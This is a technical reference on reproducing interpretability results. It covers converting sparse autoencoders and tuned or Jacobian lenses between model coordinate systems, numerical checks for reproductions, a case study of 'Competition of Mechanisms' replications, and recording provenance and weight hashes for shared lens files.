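A tool fitted on centred activations can be used on raw ones if the script first subtracts each position's mean. Using a tool fitted on raw activations with a centred model is harder, because centring has removed the mean. A script can restore it from one number per position saved during a raw run, but using the raw activations directly is simpler. Neither conversion should be needed for an RMSNorm model, where centring the writing weights is invalid.

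### Converting a tool to new coordinates

The tool can be converted exactly if the change of coordinates is reversible. Let the new activation be h′ = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix compatible with the model's norms, such as the rotations in the previous section. Anything that reads the stream must first undo M, and anything that writes to the stream must apply M to its output.

| Part of the tool | Old | New |
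|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, encoder | $W_{\text{enc}}$ | $W_{\text{enc}}M^{-1}$ |
| Sparse autoencoder, decoder and its bias | $W_{\text{dec}},\ b_{\text{dec}}$ | $MW_{\text{dec}},\ Mb_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Tuned lens | $A,\ b$ | $MAM^{-1},\ Mb$ |
| Jacobian lens | $J$ | $MJM^{-1}$ |
| Unembedding, with γ folded in | $W_U$ | $W_UM^{-1}$ |

The encoder's bias stays the same. The quarter turn near the start changed the vector (3, 1) to (−1, 3). An encoder row of (1, 0) has a dot product of 3 with the original vector. The rule changes the row to (0, 1), which has the same dot product with the rotated vector.

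If the model has a different rotation at each layer, as in SliceGPT, converting the Jacobian lens takes two matrices, and $J$ becomes $M_{\text{target}}JM_{\text{source}}^{-1}$. The conversion of a saved direction can also depend on whether it is used for reading or writing. A rotation converts both in the same way, but if $M$ doubles the whole stream, a direction for detecting a concept must be halved and a direction for adding one must be doubled.

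A sparse autoencoder that reads the output of a norm needs a similar conversion after γ and β are folded. It was trained on γ ⊙ x̂ + β, but the folded model outputs x̂. Replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and adding the original $W_{\text{enc}}\beta$ to the encoder's bias gives the same features. The decoder's output is still in the old coordinates. An autoencoder that reads the residual stream needs no change, because folding alone doesn't alter the stream.

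Centring has no inverse, which is why no formula of this kind rescues the tuned lens above.

### The scale of a sparse autoencoder's input

Researchers often multiply activations by a constant, to give them a convenient size, before training a sparse autoencoder on them. The constant is part of the fitted autoencoder, and its effect depends on the rule that determines which features are active.

The autoencoders in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public set for Gemma 2, use the JumpReLU function, which leaves a feature's value unchanged above that feature's learned threshold and sets it to zero below. Suppose such an autoencoder was trained on activations multiplied by 0.01, and two of its features each have a threshold of 2 and no bias. For one raw activation, the dot products with their encoder rows are 300 and 50.

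| Scaling applied | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Once, as in training | 3 | 0 (0.5 is below the threshold) |
| Not at all | 300 | 50 |
| Twice | 0 (0.03 is below the threshold) | 0 |

Without the scaling, features activate that should be off. Scaling twice has the opposite effect, and is an easy mistake to make because the publisher may have already built the scaling constant s into the autoencoder's weights. This is done by multiplying $W_{\text{enc}}$ by s and dividing $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ by s. The published version then takes raw activations as input.

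A scaling mistake can go unnoticed with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest features. If the autoencoder has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive constant doesn't change which features are largest, so the selected features are right but their strengths and the reconstructed activation are wrong.

SAELens, a widely used library for training and sharing sparse autoencoders, stores the hook point and the `normalize_activations` setting in each autoencoder's configuration. These are the first two entries to compare with the script. The model version also has to match. Gemma Scope includes some autoencoders trained on the instruction-tuned 9B model, which can't be told apart by shape from those trained on the base model.

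Some autoencoders normalise each activation separately. *ScopeSAE* (2026) subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, then saves both numbers so that it can reverse the step. The warning about centring therefore doesn't apply to its features, because the raw x and the centred x both become (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) and activate the same features. But ScopeSAE selects the layer separately for each token, so giving it every token's activation from layer 12, for instance, would still be a mismatch.

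### Retraining gives different features

A researcher who doesn't have the original Jacobian lens can fit a new one on the same activations, because the fit has no random starting point and varies only with the text sample. Retraining a sparse autoencoder, however, usually gives a different set of features, even on the same activations.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. The result held across several layers of three models. ReLU autoencoders, an older design, trained with a penalty on total activation were more stable across seeds than TopK ones, even when both were equally sparse.

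An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), described its training runs as robust to the seed. It compared two seeds, and changing the seed also changed the data samples. Both findings can be right, because two autoencoders can reconstruct activations equally well with different features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each autoencoder feature has a similar counterpart in another independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features mattered little individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

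But the unstable features still carried some signal. In a synthetic model where Gerasimov and colleagues knew the true features, autoencoders trained with different seeds could find the right low-dimensional space but learn different directions within it. For instance, one seed might learn (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but no feature from one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature from the other. If we compared features one at a time, this would look like a complete failure to reproduce.

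Checking a claim about a numbered feature therefore requires the original autoencoder file. If five features each had an independent 30% chance of reappearing, all five would reappear in about 1 retraining in 400. That is probably too pessimistic for an important result, since the most important features are also more stable. With a new autoencoder, a researcher can look for the closest match to each original feature. Where no match is close, they can test whether the space spanned by a group of the original features has reappeared.

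## Test whether a result has been reproduced

The tests below are in order of how much compute they need. The first few need one short run of the model, and the last needs a second fit of the lens. It's best to stop at the first failure, because a wrong token or checkpoint usually makes the later tests fail too.

1. Token IDs. Both runs should process exactly the same list of integers. If they don't, look at the tokenizer, the chat template and the start token.
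2. Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the output probabilities. These should agree for every token at every position. Logits are the wrong thing to compare, because centring the unembedding shifts them. A failure here means that the two runs compute different functions, because of different weights, an implementation error or an invalid processing step.
3. Residual vectors, first as they are and then after subtracting each vector's mean. If they agree only after the subtraction, one copy has centred weights. If they still disagree, the runs may be reading different layers, or one model may use a rotated basis. A rotation preserves the dot products between vectors at different positions, so comparing those tells the two cases apart.
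4. The lens at the last layer. A logit lens on the last block's output should give the model's own log-probabilities. If it doesn't, the code has probably skipped the final norm, applied it twice or left out a cap on the logits.
5. A prompt with a known answer. On a prompt about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, *JLence* found "Paris" between ranks 11 and 61 at layers 8 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B with the Jacobian lens. The logit lens ranked it between 50,000 and 120,000 in the middle layers. If a new Jacobian lens does no better than the logit lens on this prompt, something is wrong with the fit or the way the code applies it.
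6. A published artifact. A new fit should agree with the shared one, ideally on the same text, so that sampling differences don't hide an error.
7. A repeated fit on different text, which gives the noise floor.

The first three take a few lines of code:

```python
def gap(a, b):
    return (a - b).abs().max().item()

def centre(h):
    return h - h.mean(-1, keepdim=True)

assert torch.equal(ids_a, ids_b)
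print(gap(logits_a.log_softmax(-1), logits_b.log_softmax(-1)))
print(gap(resid_a, resid_b))
print(gap(centre(resid_a), centre(resid_b)))
```

For the earlier example's x = (4, 1, 1) and its centred copy (2, −1, −1), the last two lines would print 2 and 0.

Some publishers include a known answer to check against. For example, senku21x shares a Jacobian lens for Qwen3-8B with a saved readout for a prompt about Italy and the euro. The readout came from a pilot fit rather than the final lens, so a reproduction should produce similar words but not identical numbers.

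### Measuring the noise floor

The usual way to measure the noise floor is to split the text sample in half and fit a lens on each half. If each lens has an independent error of size e, the two lenses differ by about √2 e, and their average has an error of e/√2. The error of the full fit is therefore about half the difference between the two lenses.

Each layer needs its own noise floor. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an independent engineer's analysis of the method on GPT-2 medium, found that the error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts. Layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so it would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same precision. According to the page for *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, a planned set of lenses, shallow layers can stay imprecise even with 1,000 prompts.

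### Finding the step that went wrong

If the log-probabilities disagree, the fault lies at the first point where the two computations differ. To find it, TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends comparing the embedding, then each block's output, then the final norm and the logits. Both models should run in float32 with eager attention and no dropout.

The guide compares each block's output with an entry in Hugging Face's list of hidden states. If the entry for the last block is already normalised, the comparison can show a mismatch there even when the block outputs agree.

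The TransformerLens guide also suggests starting with a one-token prompt, then trying 5 to 10 tokens, then longer prompts. According to the guide, most faults in a new adapter show up with one token. But the most common cause on its list, a wrong rotary setting, can't show up that way, because every ordinary head gives a single token an attention weight of 1, whatever the query and key are. If the one-token test passes and longer prompts fail, the fault is probably in the attention scores.

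TransformerLens tests GPT-2 in several variants to separate loading errors from processing errors. A researcher can do the same with any model that both loaders support.

| Compare | A difference points to |
|---|---|
| The raw bridge and Hugging Face | The bridge's adapter or attention code |
| The raw bridge and one with `no_processing=True` | The layer that supplies the old hook names |
| A bridge with `no_processing=True` and a fully processed one | A folding or centring step |
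| The processed bridge and the old loader's defaults | Either implementation |
| The bridge and the old loader, both unprocessed | An error unrelated to folding or centring |

If processing is at fault, the next step is to switch on `fold_ln`, `center_writing_weights`, `center_unembed` and `fold_value_biases` one at a time, each on a freshly loaded model. Comparing logits instead of log-probabilities would make `center_unembed` look like the cause when it isn't.

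The old loader is a useful reference for old results, but it has had errors, so Hugging Face is a more reliable reference for the model itself.

### What nnterp tests when it loads a model

nnterp runs some tests automatically. Dumas lists four: the outputs have the expected shapes, each token's attention probabilities sum to 1, changing an activation changes the output, and skipping a layer preserves causality. The attention tests run only if the user turns on access to attention probabilities.

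According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, setting `allow_dispatch=False`, which delays loading the weights, skips some of the tests. The library also warns users if nobody has tested their versions of NNsight and Transformers, and they can then run the tests themselves:

```bash
python -m nnterp run_tests --model-names "gpt2"
```

These tests are good at finding structural errors, such as a block that returns a tensor instead of a tuple. But every block's output has the same shape, so a script that reads layer 11 instead of layer 12 would pass. A script with the wrong checkpoint, a missing start token or a lens fitted on another model would also pass. nnterp also can't guarantee that the model uses the attention probabilities exactly as the hook shows them, because some implementations may change them afterwards.

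### Checks on a Jacobian lens

Two further checks of a Jacobian lens don't need a published lens. The first is to replace the Jacobian with the identity matrix, which should give exactly the logit lens. The informal GPT-2 replication found a difference of 0, as did *JLence* on four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It is reasonable to expect exactly 0 because multiplying by 1 and adding zeros causes no rounding.

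The second check compares the Jacobian with the effect of a small change to the network's activations. If F is the rest of the network, v is a direction and ε is a small step, then

$$Jv\approx\frac{F(h+\varepsilon v)-F(h-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The GPT-2 replication did this in float64 because GPT-2's late residual vectors are long, and subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers loses precision. The relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷.

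For example, suppose an output coordinate is near 1,000 and has a derivative of 1. Neighbouring float32 numbers at that size are about 0.00006 apart. With a step of ε = 0.001, the two outputs differ by 0.002, so a single rounding step is a 3% error. With ε = 0.1, it's 0.03%. On Gemma-2-9b in float32, *JLence* measured errors of 33%, 7% and 0.5% with steps of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The 33% error came from the check, not the Jacobian. Too large a step also causes errors, because the network isn't linear.

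The identity check removes the fitted matrix, so it would pass even if that matrix contained random numbers. The finite-difference check can't detect a wrong convention, as the Olmo errors showed.

The numerical checks also don't test any claim about what the lens reveals. *JLence* passed all its numerical checks and reproduced five of the six findings it tested. It did not reproduce the finding that the lens directions matter specifically for reasoning. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b, removing 40 lens directions reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing 40 random directions reduced it by 31.8%. More automatic abilities fell by 17.4% with the lens directions removed and by 42.9% with the random ones removed. The lens directions therefore seemed no more important for reasoning than random ones.

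This result doesn't refute the original claim, which was based on much larger models and a different way of choosing the directions. But no numerical check would have predicted the result, and finding it required an experiment with a random control.

### Rounding or a bug?

Mathematically identical calculations may not give identical bits, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy*, so most of these tests need a tolerance. In float32 with eager attention, the largest difference between TransformerLens and Hugging Face is typically below 0.00005, and TransformerLens treats 0.0001 or more as suspicious. The limit is 0.0005 with PyTorch's faster built-in attention and 0.01 for bfloat16.

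Fixed limits like these don't suit large numbers. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits stored in that format and range are either equal or differ by more than the 0.01 limit. In float32, a residual coordinate between 2,048 and 4,096 can only change in steps of about 0.00024, which is more than the 0.0001 limit. For vectors with large norms, dividing the difference by the norm makes more sense.

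A better test is to run both versions in float64. Differences due to rounding should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while a bug's effect should stay the same size. (The test can mislead if part of the code converts to float32 internally, as some norms do.)

For a model too large for float64, the documentation for AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its AI chips, uses a ratio:

$$R=\frac{\lVert\text{new version in bfloat16}-\text{original in float32}\rVert}{\lVert\text{original in bfloat16}-\text{original in float32}\rVert}.$$

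R is the new version's distance from the float32 original, divided by the error that lower precision causes by itself. If the distance is 0.42 and the error is 0.4, R is 1.05. AWS Neuron treats values below 1.2 as acceptable, so a small bug can still pass. If a bug adds an error of 0.1 at right angles to the rounding error of 0.4, the total is √(0.4² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.41, and R is about 1.03.

A fitted lens varies with its text sample by much more than rounding error, so the tolerance for comparing lenses has to be based on that variation, the noise floor. In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, the cosine similarity was 0.96 when the code had a layer-numbering error. Correcting the error raised it to 0.9984, which is 25 times closer to 1. The error could be missed if 0.96 were judged against the similarity of random directions, which is near 0 in thousands of dimensions.

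A useful control is to compare each new layer with the published lens for that layer and for the layers on either side. If a neighbouring layer matches better, the layer numbering is probably wrong.

### Choosing a measure of agreement

The score also depends on the measure. The table compares lens logits for three tokens in an original and a reproduction.

| Original | Reproduction | Cosine | Same top token? | KL divergence |
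|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0) | (8, 6, 0) | 1 | Yes | 0.12 nats |
| (4, 3, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 | No | 0.46 nats |
| (4, 3.9, 0) | (3.9, 4, 0) | 0.9997 | No | 0.005 nats |

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on scale, so it doesn't reflect the extra confidence in the first row. In the second row, it is 0.96 even though the lens gives a different answer. Adding a constant to every logit also changes it, so it's better suited to comparing directions than logits.

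Rank overlap, such as the number of tokens that two top-five lists share, suits claims about word lists. It can exaggerate tiny differences, as in the third row, where the top two tokens were almost tied. It can also be high because both lenses list the same commas and common words.

KL divergence is the best default for comparing readouts because it compares the whole distribution and isn't affected by adding a constant to every logit. But it doesn't show whether the model uses the information being read out. Testing that requires changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output.

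*JLence* swapped the lens direction for France with the one for China. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b, this changed the answer to a question about France's capital from "Paris" to "Beijing", but it also changed the answer for Germany to "Beijing", with a probability of 0.72. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "Beijing" for Germany stayed around 0.005. Without Germany as a control, the edit would have seemed specific to France in both models.

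A causal test would also reveal the 32-fold difference in steering strength described earlier, which cosine similarity ignores.

### A reproduction in practice

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied what a model outputs when the prompt contradicts a fact from its training data. One of their prompts is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either recall "Apple" or copy "Google". They concluded that a few attention heads largely determine which of the two it outputs.

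*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeats the original paper's main experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, then extends them to Llama 3.1 8B. The team used the original code, but had to collect it from several branches and fix errors that changed the results.

Dotsinski and colleagues found the first discrepancy in the data. According to the original study, the dataset contained only prompts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. In the new test, GPT-2 small completed 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly, and Pythia completed 9,137. The cause is unclear. It could be a faulty filter or a difference in tokens, such as a missing start token. Saved token IDs would have made the cause easier to identify. The team filtered the prompts again, which left 6,098 for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia.

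With the new data, most of the original findings held on both models. Attention layers mattered more than MLPs. In GPT-2 small, they added up to about 1.3 logits to the false answer's lead, compared with about 0.7 for MLPs. A small number of heads in the later layers had most of the influence. When Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of factual answers rose from 5% to 46%. (They call this "ablation", although it strengthens the heads. It works because the heads suppress copying.)

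Neither the original study's Pythia results nor the new ones supported its claim that factual information is located at the position of the subject ("iPhone").

The findings also depended on the prompts. Over half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about cars or computers, and many of the product names, such as "Honda Aviator", contain the answer. After the change to the two heads, factual answers outnumbered false ones in only three subject categories. Rewriting the prompt's second sentence as a question raised factual answers to about 50% without any change to the heads. Combining the question with the change to the heads gave a reported 94%, but that figure excludes answers that were neither factual nor the false one in the prompt. The model answered factually on 64% of all 4,329 prompts.

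On Llama 3.1 8B, the factual and false answers still competed, but Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Switching it off, or strengthening the two most factual heads, raised factual answers from 15% to only 22%. The last layer also accounted for about half of the final logits, which they found hard to explain. Normalisation might partly explain this. Their formula for the logit lens omits the final norm, without which logits grow with the length of the residual vector. But the formula may be shorthand for a lens that includes the norm.

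### What the missing settings could change

Dotsinski and colleagues don't say which TransformerLens version or processing settings they used. They write that the library preserves the original weights, but its standard loader at the time folded and centred them by default.

This probably doesn't change the main conclusions. The comparison between attention and MLPs uses the difference between two tokens' logits, which centring the unembedding doesn't affect. The claims about position are more likely to be affected, because they compare one token's logit across positions, and centring shifts that logit by a different amount at each position.

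The experiment on the two heads could also give different percentages depending on whether value biases are folded. The formula multiplies one attention weight by five without rescaling the others, so the weights no longer sum to one, and folding then changes the result. In the earlier example, a head had values of 5 and 1, a value bias of 2, and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying the second attention weight by five gives 0.75 × 7 + 1.25 × 3 = 9 without folding, but 0.75 × 5 + 1.25 × 1 + 2 = 7 with it. This could affect GPT-2 and Pythia, which have value biases, but not Llama, which has none.

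A second reproduction on GPT-2, *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues, 2025), partly avoids the problem by adding a measure based on probabilities, which centring can't change. Wiegman and colleagues reproduced the finding that the competition happens mainly in later layers, but they interpret the "factual" heads differently, as heads that regulate copying by penalising false information and rewarding true information.

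Whether the Llama result counts as a failure depends on the original claim. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond: their function, their position, when they appear in training, how they relate to other components, and where they lie in weight space. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds for each of four Pythia model sizes. The heads consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied more than their timing.

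There is therefore no reason to expect head 7 of layer 10 to do the same job in Llama as in GPT-2. The broader claim that a few heads determine the outcome could have held in both models. The Llama result is evidence that it doesn't, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the method may have missed the relevant heads.

### From symptom to deciding test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
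|---|---|---|
| Token lists differ by one at the start | A missing or doubled start token | Feed the same saved IDs to both models |
| Two identical runs differ noticeably | Dropout is on | Check `model.training` and every dropout layer |
| Logits differ by the same amount for every token at a position | Centred unembedding | Compare log-probabilities |
| Log-probabilities match but residual vectors don't | Centred writing weights | Subtract each vector's mean |
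| They still differ, but their dot products match | A rotated basis | Fit a rotation on some prompts and test it on others |
| Embeddings differ by a constant factor | Missing or doubled embedding scale | Compare the factor with the square root of the residual dimension |
| One token matches but longer prompts don't | Rotary settings or the attention mask | Compare attention scores in the first layer that differs |
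| Only the last block's output differs | Hugging Face has already applied the final norm | Pass that output straight to the unembedding |
| The last-layer lens doesn't match the model's output | The norm or γ is missing or doubled, or a logit cap is missing | Call the model's own norm and output head, including any cap |
| Raw weights match but processed ones don't | An invalid folding or centring step | Switch on one step at a time, reloading the model each time |
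| A small difference stays the same in float64 | A bug | Find the first layer where it appears |
| A lens agrees well, but less well than two repeated fits | The wrong layer, target or averaging rule | Compare neighbouring layers, then change one convention at a time |
| Word lists match but steering strengths don't | Summing in one lens and averaging in the other | Compare the lengths of the lens vectors |
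| Every numerical test passes but the claimed effect is missing | The claim may not hold for this model or these prompts | Repeat the experiment with random directions and new prompts |

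## Record provenance with a shared artifact

Several of the tests in the previous section are needed only because the publisher of a lens didn't record the layer numbering, the start token or the library settings. Publishers know these details when they fit a lens, but anyone else may struggle to recover them later. Current practice ranges from sharing only a file of matrices to using a format whose software checks the model's weights before applying the lens.

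### What tuned-lens files carry

Each shared tuned lens has a file of matrices and a short configuration file, which gives the model's name, its dimensions and sometimes its commit.

The earliest lens files included a copy of the model's final norm and unembedding, which made the files larger but prevented users from decoding with the wrong ones. For GPT-2, the unembedding takes up 154 MB and the lens's own matrices 28 MB. In April 2023, levmckinney moved the lenses to a smaller format that uses the norm and unembedding from whichever model the user loads. The new configuration files replaced the copy with a hash of the unembedding, a 64-character code computed from the matrix. According to Tuned Lens' *tuned_lens.nn.unembed*, the hash is meant to identify the model.

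The conversion script tested each layer by passing ten random vectors through the old and new lenses and requiring the log-probabilities to agree to about 0.0001. The old lens used its stored norm and unembedding, and the new one used the current model's, so the test would have failed if either had changed since the fit. It couldn't detect changes to the rest of the model.

The script also recorded a commit, but it looked up the newest one on the day of the conversion. If the owner had replaced the weights after the lens was trained, the configuration file would contain the wrong commit.

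AlignmentResearch's commit history shows that the GPT-2 Large lens was converted on 25 April and its hash was removed on 21 May. The commit *Remove broken unembeding hashes*, by levmckinney, deleted the hashes from 22 of 28 configuration files without explaining what was broken. The April files misspelled the field's name as "unemebd_hash", but renaming the field would have fixed that. The six remaining hashes all belong to LLaMA-family models, whose lenses were added in mid-May. One possible explanation is that the hashing code changed around then and the older values no longer matched. Recomputing the GPT-2 hash at the recorded commit would be one way to test this.

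After the removal, 14 of the 28 files had a commit but no hash, 6 had a hash but no commit, and 8 had neither. Seven of those eight are for retrained Pythia models, whose names had earlier referred to different weights. The deleted hashes for the old and new 410M models differed, so a working hash field would have revealed that mix-up.

The configuration files also leave out how the publisher fitted the lens. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the collection has two lenses with different matrices but identical configuration files. Only a folder name, "hh-rlhf", suggests that one of them used a different dataset. chutommy's *Tuned Lenses* also puts the dataset in the folder name, as in "tuned-lens--qwen3-8b--pile-val", which works until someone moves or renames the folder.

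Other settings are missing from the configuration and can't be recovered from the folder name. The training command can load the model in 8-bit precision, but the configuration has no field for precision. It also has no field for folding, although the lens needs an unfolded unembedding. levmckinney's *Remove migration utils* shows two versions of the online demo side by side. Only one puts a start token before the text, and readers can't tell from the lens's configuration which version is right.

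### What Jacobian lenses carry

The Jacobian lenses published in 2026 vary even more. Some folders include little more than the name of the fitting library and a licence. The table compares five better-documented ones.

| Lens | Model's commit | Description of the fit | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kameshr, Qwen2.5-7B | No | Numbers of prompts and random projections | None with the file |
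| solarkyle, five models | First 12 characters | Text, number of prompts, precision | Saved evaluation results |
| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | No | Separate file of conventions | Known answer and layer-by-layer scores, from a pilot fit |
| *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* | No, but names the 4-bit checkpoint | Text, layers, number and length of prompts | Both half-sample lenses and convergence logs |
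| *Alpha BLAH Jacobian Lens* | Full commit and a fingerprint | Estimator, positions, text and command | Convergence and numerical checks |

Kameshr calls the files in *jspace-lenses* self-describing. (This collection is separate from solarkyle's, which has almost the same name.) Their fields include the model's name, the number of prompts and the creation date, but not the commit, target layer or skipped positions. The date helps a little, since someone can use it to look up the newest commit on that day.

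The fit also estimates each matrix from 32 random projections, so two fits on the same text can differ unless they use the same random seed. The listed fields don't include a seed.

solarkyle's card lists the commit for each model at the time of the fit. But the example code on the same card loads the model by name alone, without the commit. A loader that read the commit from the lens file would avoid this. It would also make mistakes in the record easier to notice, because a wrong commit would stop the code from working.

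The Qwen3-8B lens comes with a separate file of conventions, which its card describes as required for applying the lens correctly. But the layer-by-layer scores, like the known answer, came from the pilot fit. The pilot used 100 prompts instead of 1,000, so its random error was probably about three times as large. A script that used the saved answer as a strict test could therefore reject a perfect copy of the uploaded lens. Storing the lens file's hash with each diagnostic would show which lens produced it. (The card also calls its layer-by-layer scores a "fingerprint", which has nothing to do with a hash of the weights.)

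The Inkling lens has the best evidence about its noise floor. Its publishers share both half-sample lenses, so anyone can compare them using any measure without repeating the fits, which would take about 300 GPU-hours. However, the files are large, and the merged lens alone holds 9.8 GB of matrices. A table of the noise floor at each layer would fit in a few kilobytes and be enough for most users.

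*Alpha BLAH Jacobian Lens*, for a 60-million-parameter chat model, has the most complete record. Besides the commit, it lists the hash of the weight file, the 100 fitting prompts and the command that repeats the fit. According to its card, the software checks the model's weights and won't apply the lens to a checkpoint with a different fingerprint. Someone who downloads the matrices and applies them without the software doesn't get this check.

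The card also shows why the estimator needs to be in the record. This lens measures how a change at one position affects the final vector at the same position, and it uses random signs to cancel the effects on later positions. The lens of Gurnee and colleagues includes those later effects. The Alpha lens also subtracts an average activation before multiplying and adds a different average afterwards. Both are called "Jacobian lenses", but applying one lens's formula to the other would give the wrong readout.

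### Sparse autoencoders

SAELens has a fuller configuration file than the tuned lens. Besides the hook point and the scaling of activations, the file has fields for the dataset, the length of the training texts and whether each text began with a start token. It can also store the arguments for loading the model, including TransformerLens switches such as `center_writing_weights`, which helps users avoid giving centred activations to an autoencoder trained on raw ones. The file normally identifies the model by name, without a hash of its weights.

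Neuronpedia, which hosts pages about individual features, identifies each feature by its model, autoencoder and feature number. These are enough to find the page and cite the feature, but recomputing the feature's activation also requires the autoencoder's file and configuration.

### What each kind of hash detects

A hash of the unembedding matrix is quick to compute, but it can't distinguish models that share that matrix. In the tuned-lens collection, LLaMA 13B has the same hash as Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B also share a hash, though the 13B versions don't. Fine-tuning may have left the matrix unchanged, or someone may have computed both hashes from the base model. Either way, software that relied on the hash would accept one model's lens for the other.

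Nothing else in the Vicuna file identifies the model. Its commit field is empty, and its model name, "vicuna-original-13b", looks like a local folder.

Hashing all the weights solves this problem but causes false alarms, because changing a single bit changes the hash. For example, if a publisher stores a weight as 0.1 in float32 and a user loads it in bfloat16, the weight becomes about 0.1001 and the hash changes. Loading a bfloat16 checkpoint in float32 doesn't change any values, because float32 can represent every bfloat16 number exactly. So if the published weights were in bfloat16, converting all weights to float32 before hashing gives the same hash in both formats.

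Neither hash covers settings that sit outside the weights. TransformerLens's wrong rotary base for Llama 3.1, for example, would have passed both checks.

The table assumes that the software converts the weights to float32 before hashing them.

| What changed | Unembedding hash | Hash of all weights | Is the lens still valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the README | Same | Same | Yes |
| The file format, with the same weights | Same | Same | Yes |
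| A bfloat16 checkpoint loaded in float32 | Same | Same | Yes, apart from rounding |
| A float32 checkpoint loaded in bfloat16 | Different | Different | Usually, apart from rounding |
| Fine-tuning outside the unembedding | Same | Different | Uncertain |
| Folding and centring | Different | Different | Depends on the lens |
| The rotary base or a logit cap | Same | Same | Probably not |

### What to hash

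The hash should cover the published weights before any library processes them, and the record should list the processing switches separately. Otherwise every combination of switches would need its own hash. A second hash should cover the model's configuration file, which contains settings such as the rotary base.

It also helps to keep a separate hash for each tensor, meaning each matrix or vector of weights. mofosyne's *gguf-hash* added whole-model and per-tensor hashes to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. If two sets of weights have different hashes only for the norms and the matrices that follow them, someone has probably folded the weights. If nearly all the hashes differ, the weights probably come from different checkpoints. GPT-2 has 148 tensors, so a full list of hashes would take up about 10 kB.

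```python
import hashlib

def tensor_hashes(model):
    result = {}
    for name, t in sorted(model.state_dict().items()):
        t = t.detach().cpu().float().contiguous()
        data = str(tuple(t.shape)).encode() + t.numpy().tobytes()
        result[name] = hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()
    return result

hashes = tensor_hashes(model)
lines = "\n".join(f"{name} {h}" for name, h in hashes.items())
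fingerprint = hashlib.sha256(lines.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The model has to be in its published precision when the hashes are computed. Libraries sometimes rename tensors between versions, which would change the combined fingerprint. Comparing the individual hashes without their names avoids this problem. Libraries may also pack a quantised model's weights in their own way, so the hash of the published file is safer for those models.

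Hashing the file is also the easiest option for ordinary checkpoints, because Hugging Face already stores a SHA-256 hash for each large file. If two file hashes differ, the next step is to compare the tensors, since the files may differ only in format.

If the publisher includes the token IDs of a short prompt and the activation vector at the hook point, a user can run the prompt and compare the vectors. This checks the weights, settings, layer and processing together. It can also distinguish a rounding error from a different model, whereas a hash only shows whether two things are identical. For a model with 4,096 residual dimensions, the vector takes 16 kB. If the record also contains the lens's output for that vector, the user can test the lens separately from the model.

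### When to warn and when to refuse

*Jacobian Lens Playground* is a web demo for chatting with a model while viewing its lens. Its chat mode hides lenses fitted on base models, because pairing one with the instruction-tuned version would invalidate the lens. This strict approach makes sense for a public demo, since most visitors couldn't recognise a bad readout.

When the weights don't match, a research library should stop by default, explain the mismatch and let the user continue, with a note about the mismatch in the saved results. Belrose and colleagues could only find out that tuned lenses transfer to fine-tuned models by deliberately applying them to models they weren't trained on. If the library always refused to run, nobody could use it to repeat that experiment.

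| What the software finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A different commit, but the same weights and settings | Continue |
| The same model at a different precision | Warn |
| No fingerprint, as in most older files | Warn and run the known-answer test, if there is one |
| Different weights or settings | Stop unless the user overrides it |
| Processing that the tool can't handle | Stop and name the switch to change |
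| The wrong number of dimensions | Refuse |

A library that stopped whenever a record was missing would make most existing lenses unusable, and people would soon switch the check off.

### A proposed record

None of the published lenses above comes with everything a user needs. The next table gives a record compiled for this reference, not an existing standard. A field is required if a wrong guess about it could produce a plausible but incorrect readout. The optional fields help explain a discrepancy, but a user can apply the tool without them. The licence is an exception. It doesn't affect the numbers, but without one, others may not be allowed to use the file.

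| Field | What to record | Error it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Repository and full commit | Loading different weights under the same name | Required |
| Fingerprint | Hashes of the weights and configuration | Using a renamed, edited or local copy by mistake | Required |
| Tokenizer | Commit, chat template, start token | Shifted positions or a different prompt | Required |
| Precision | Format of the weights, including quantisation | Treating a 4-bit copy as the full model | Required |
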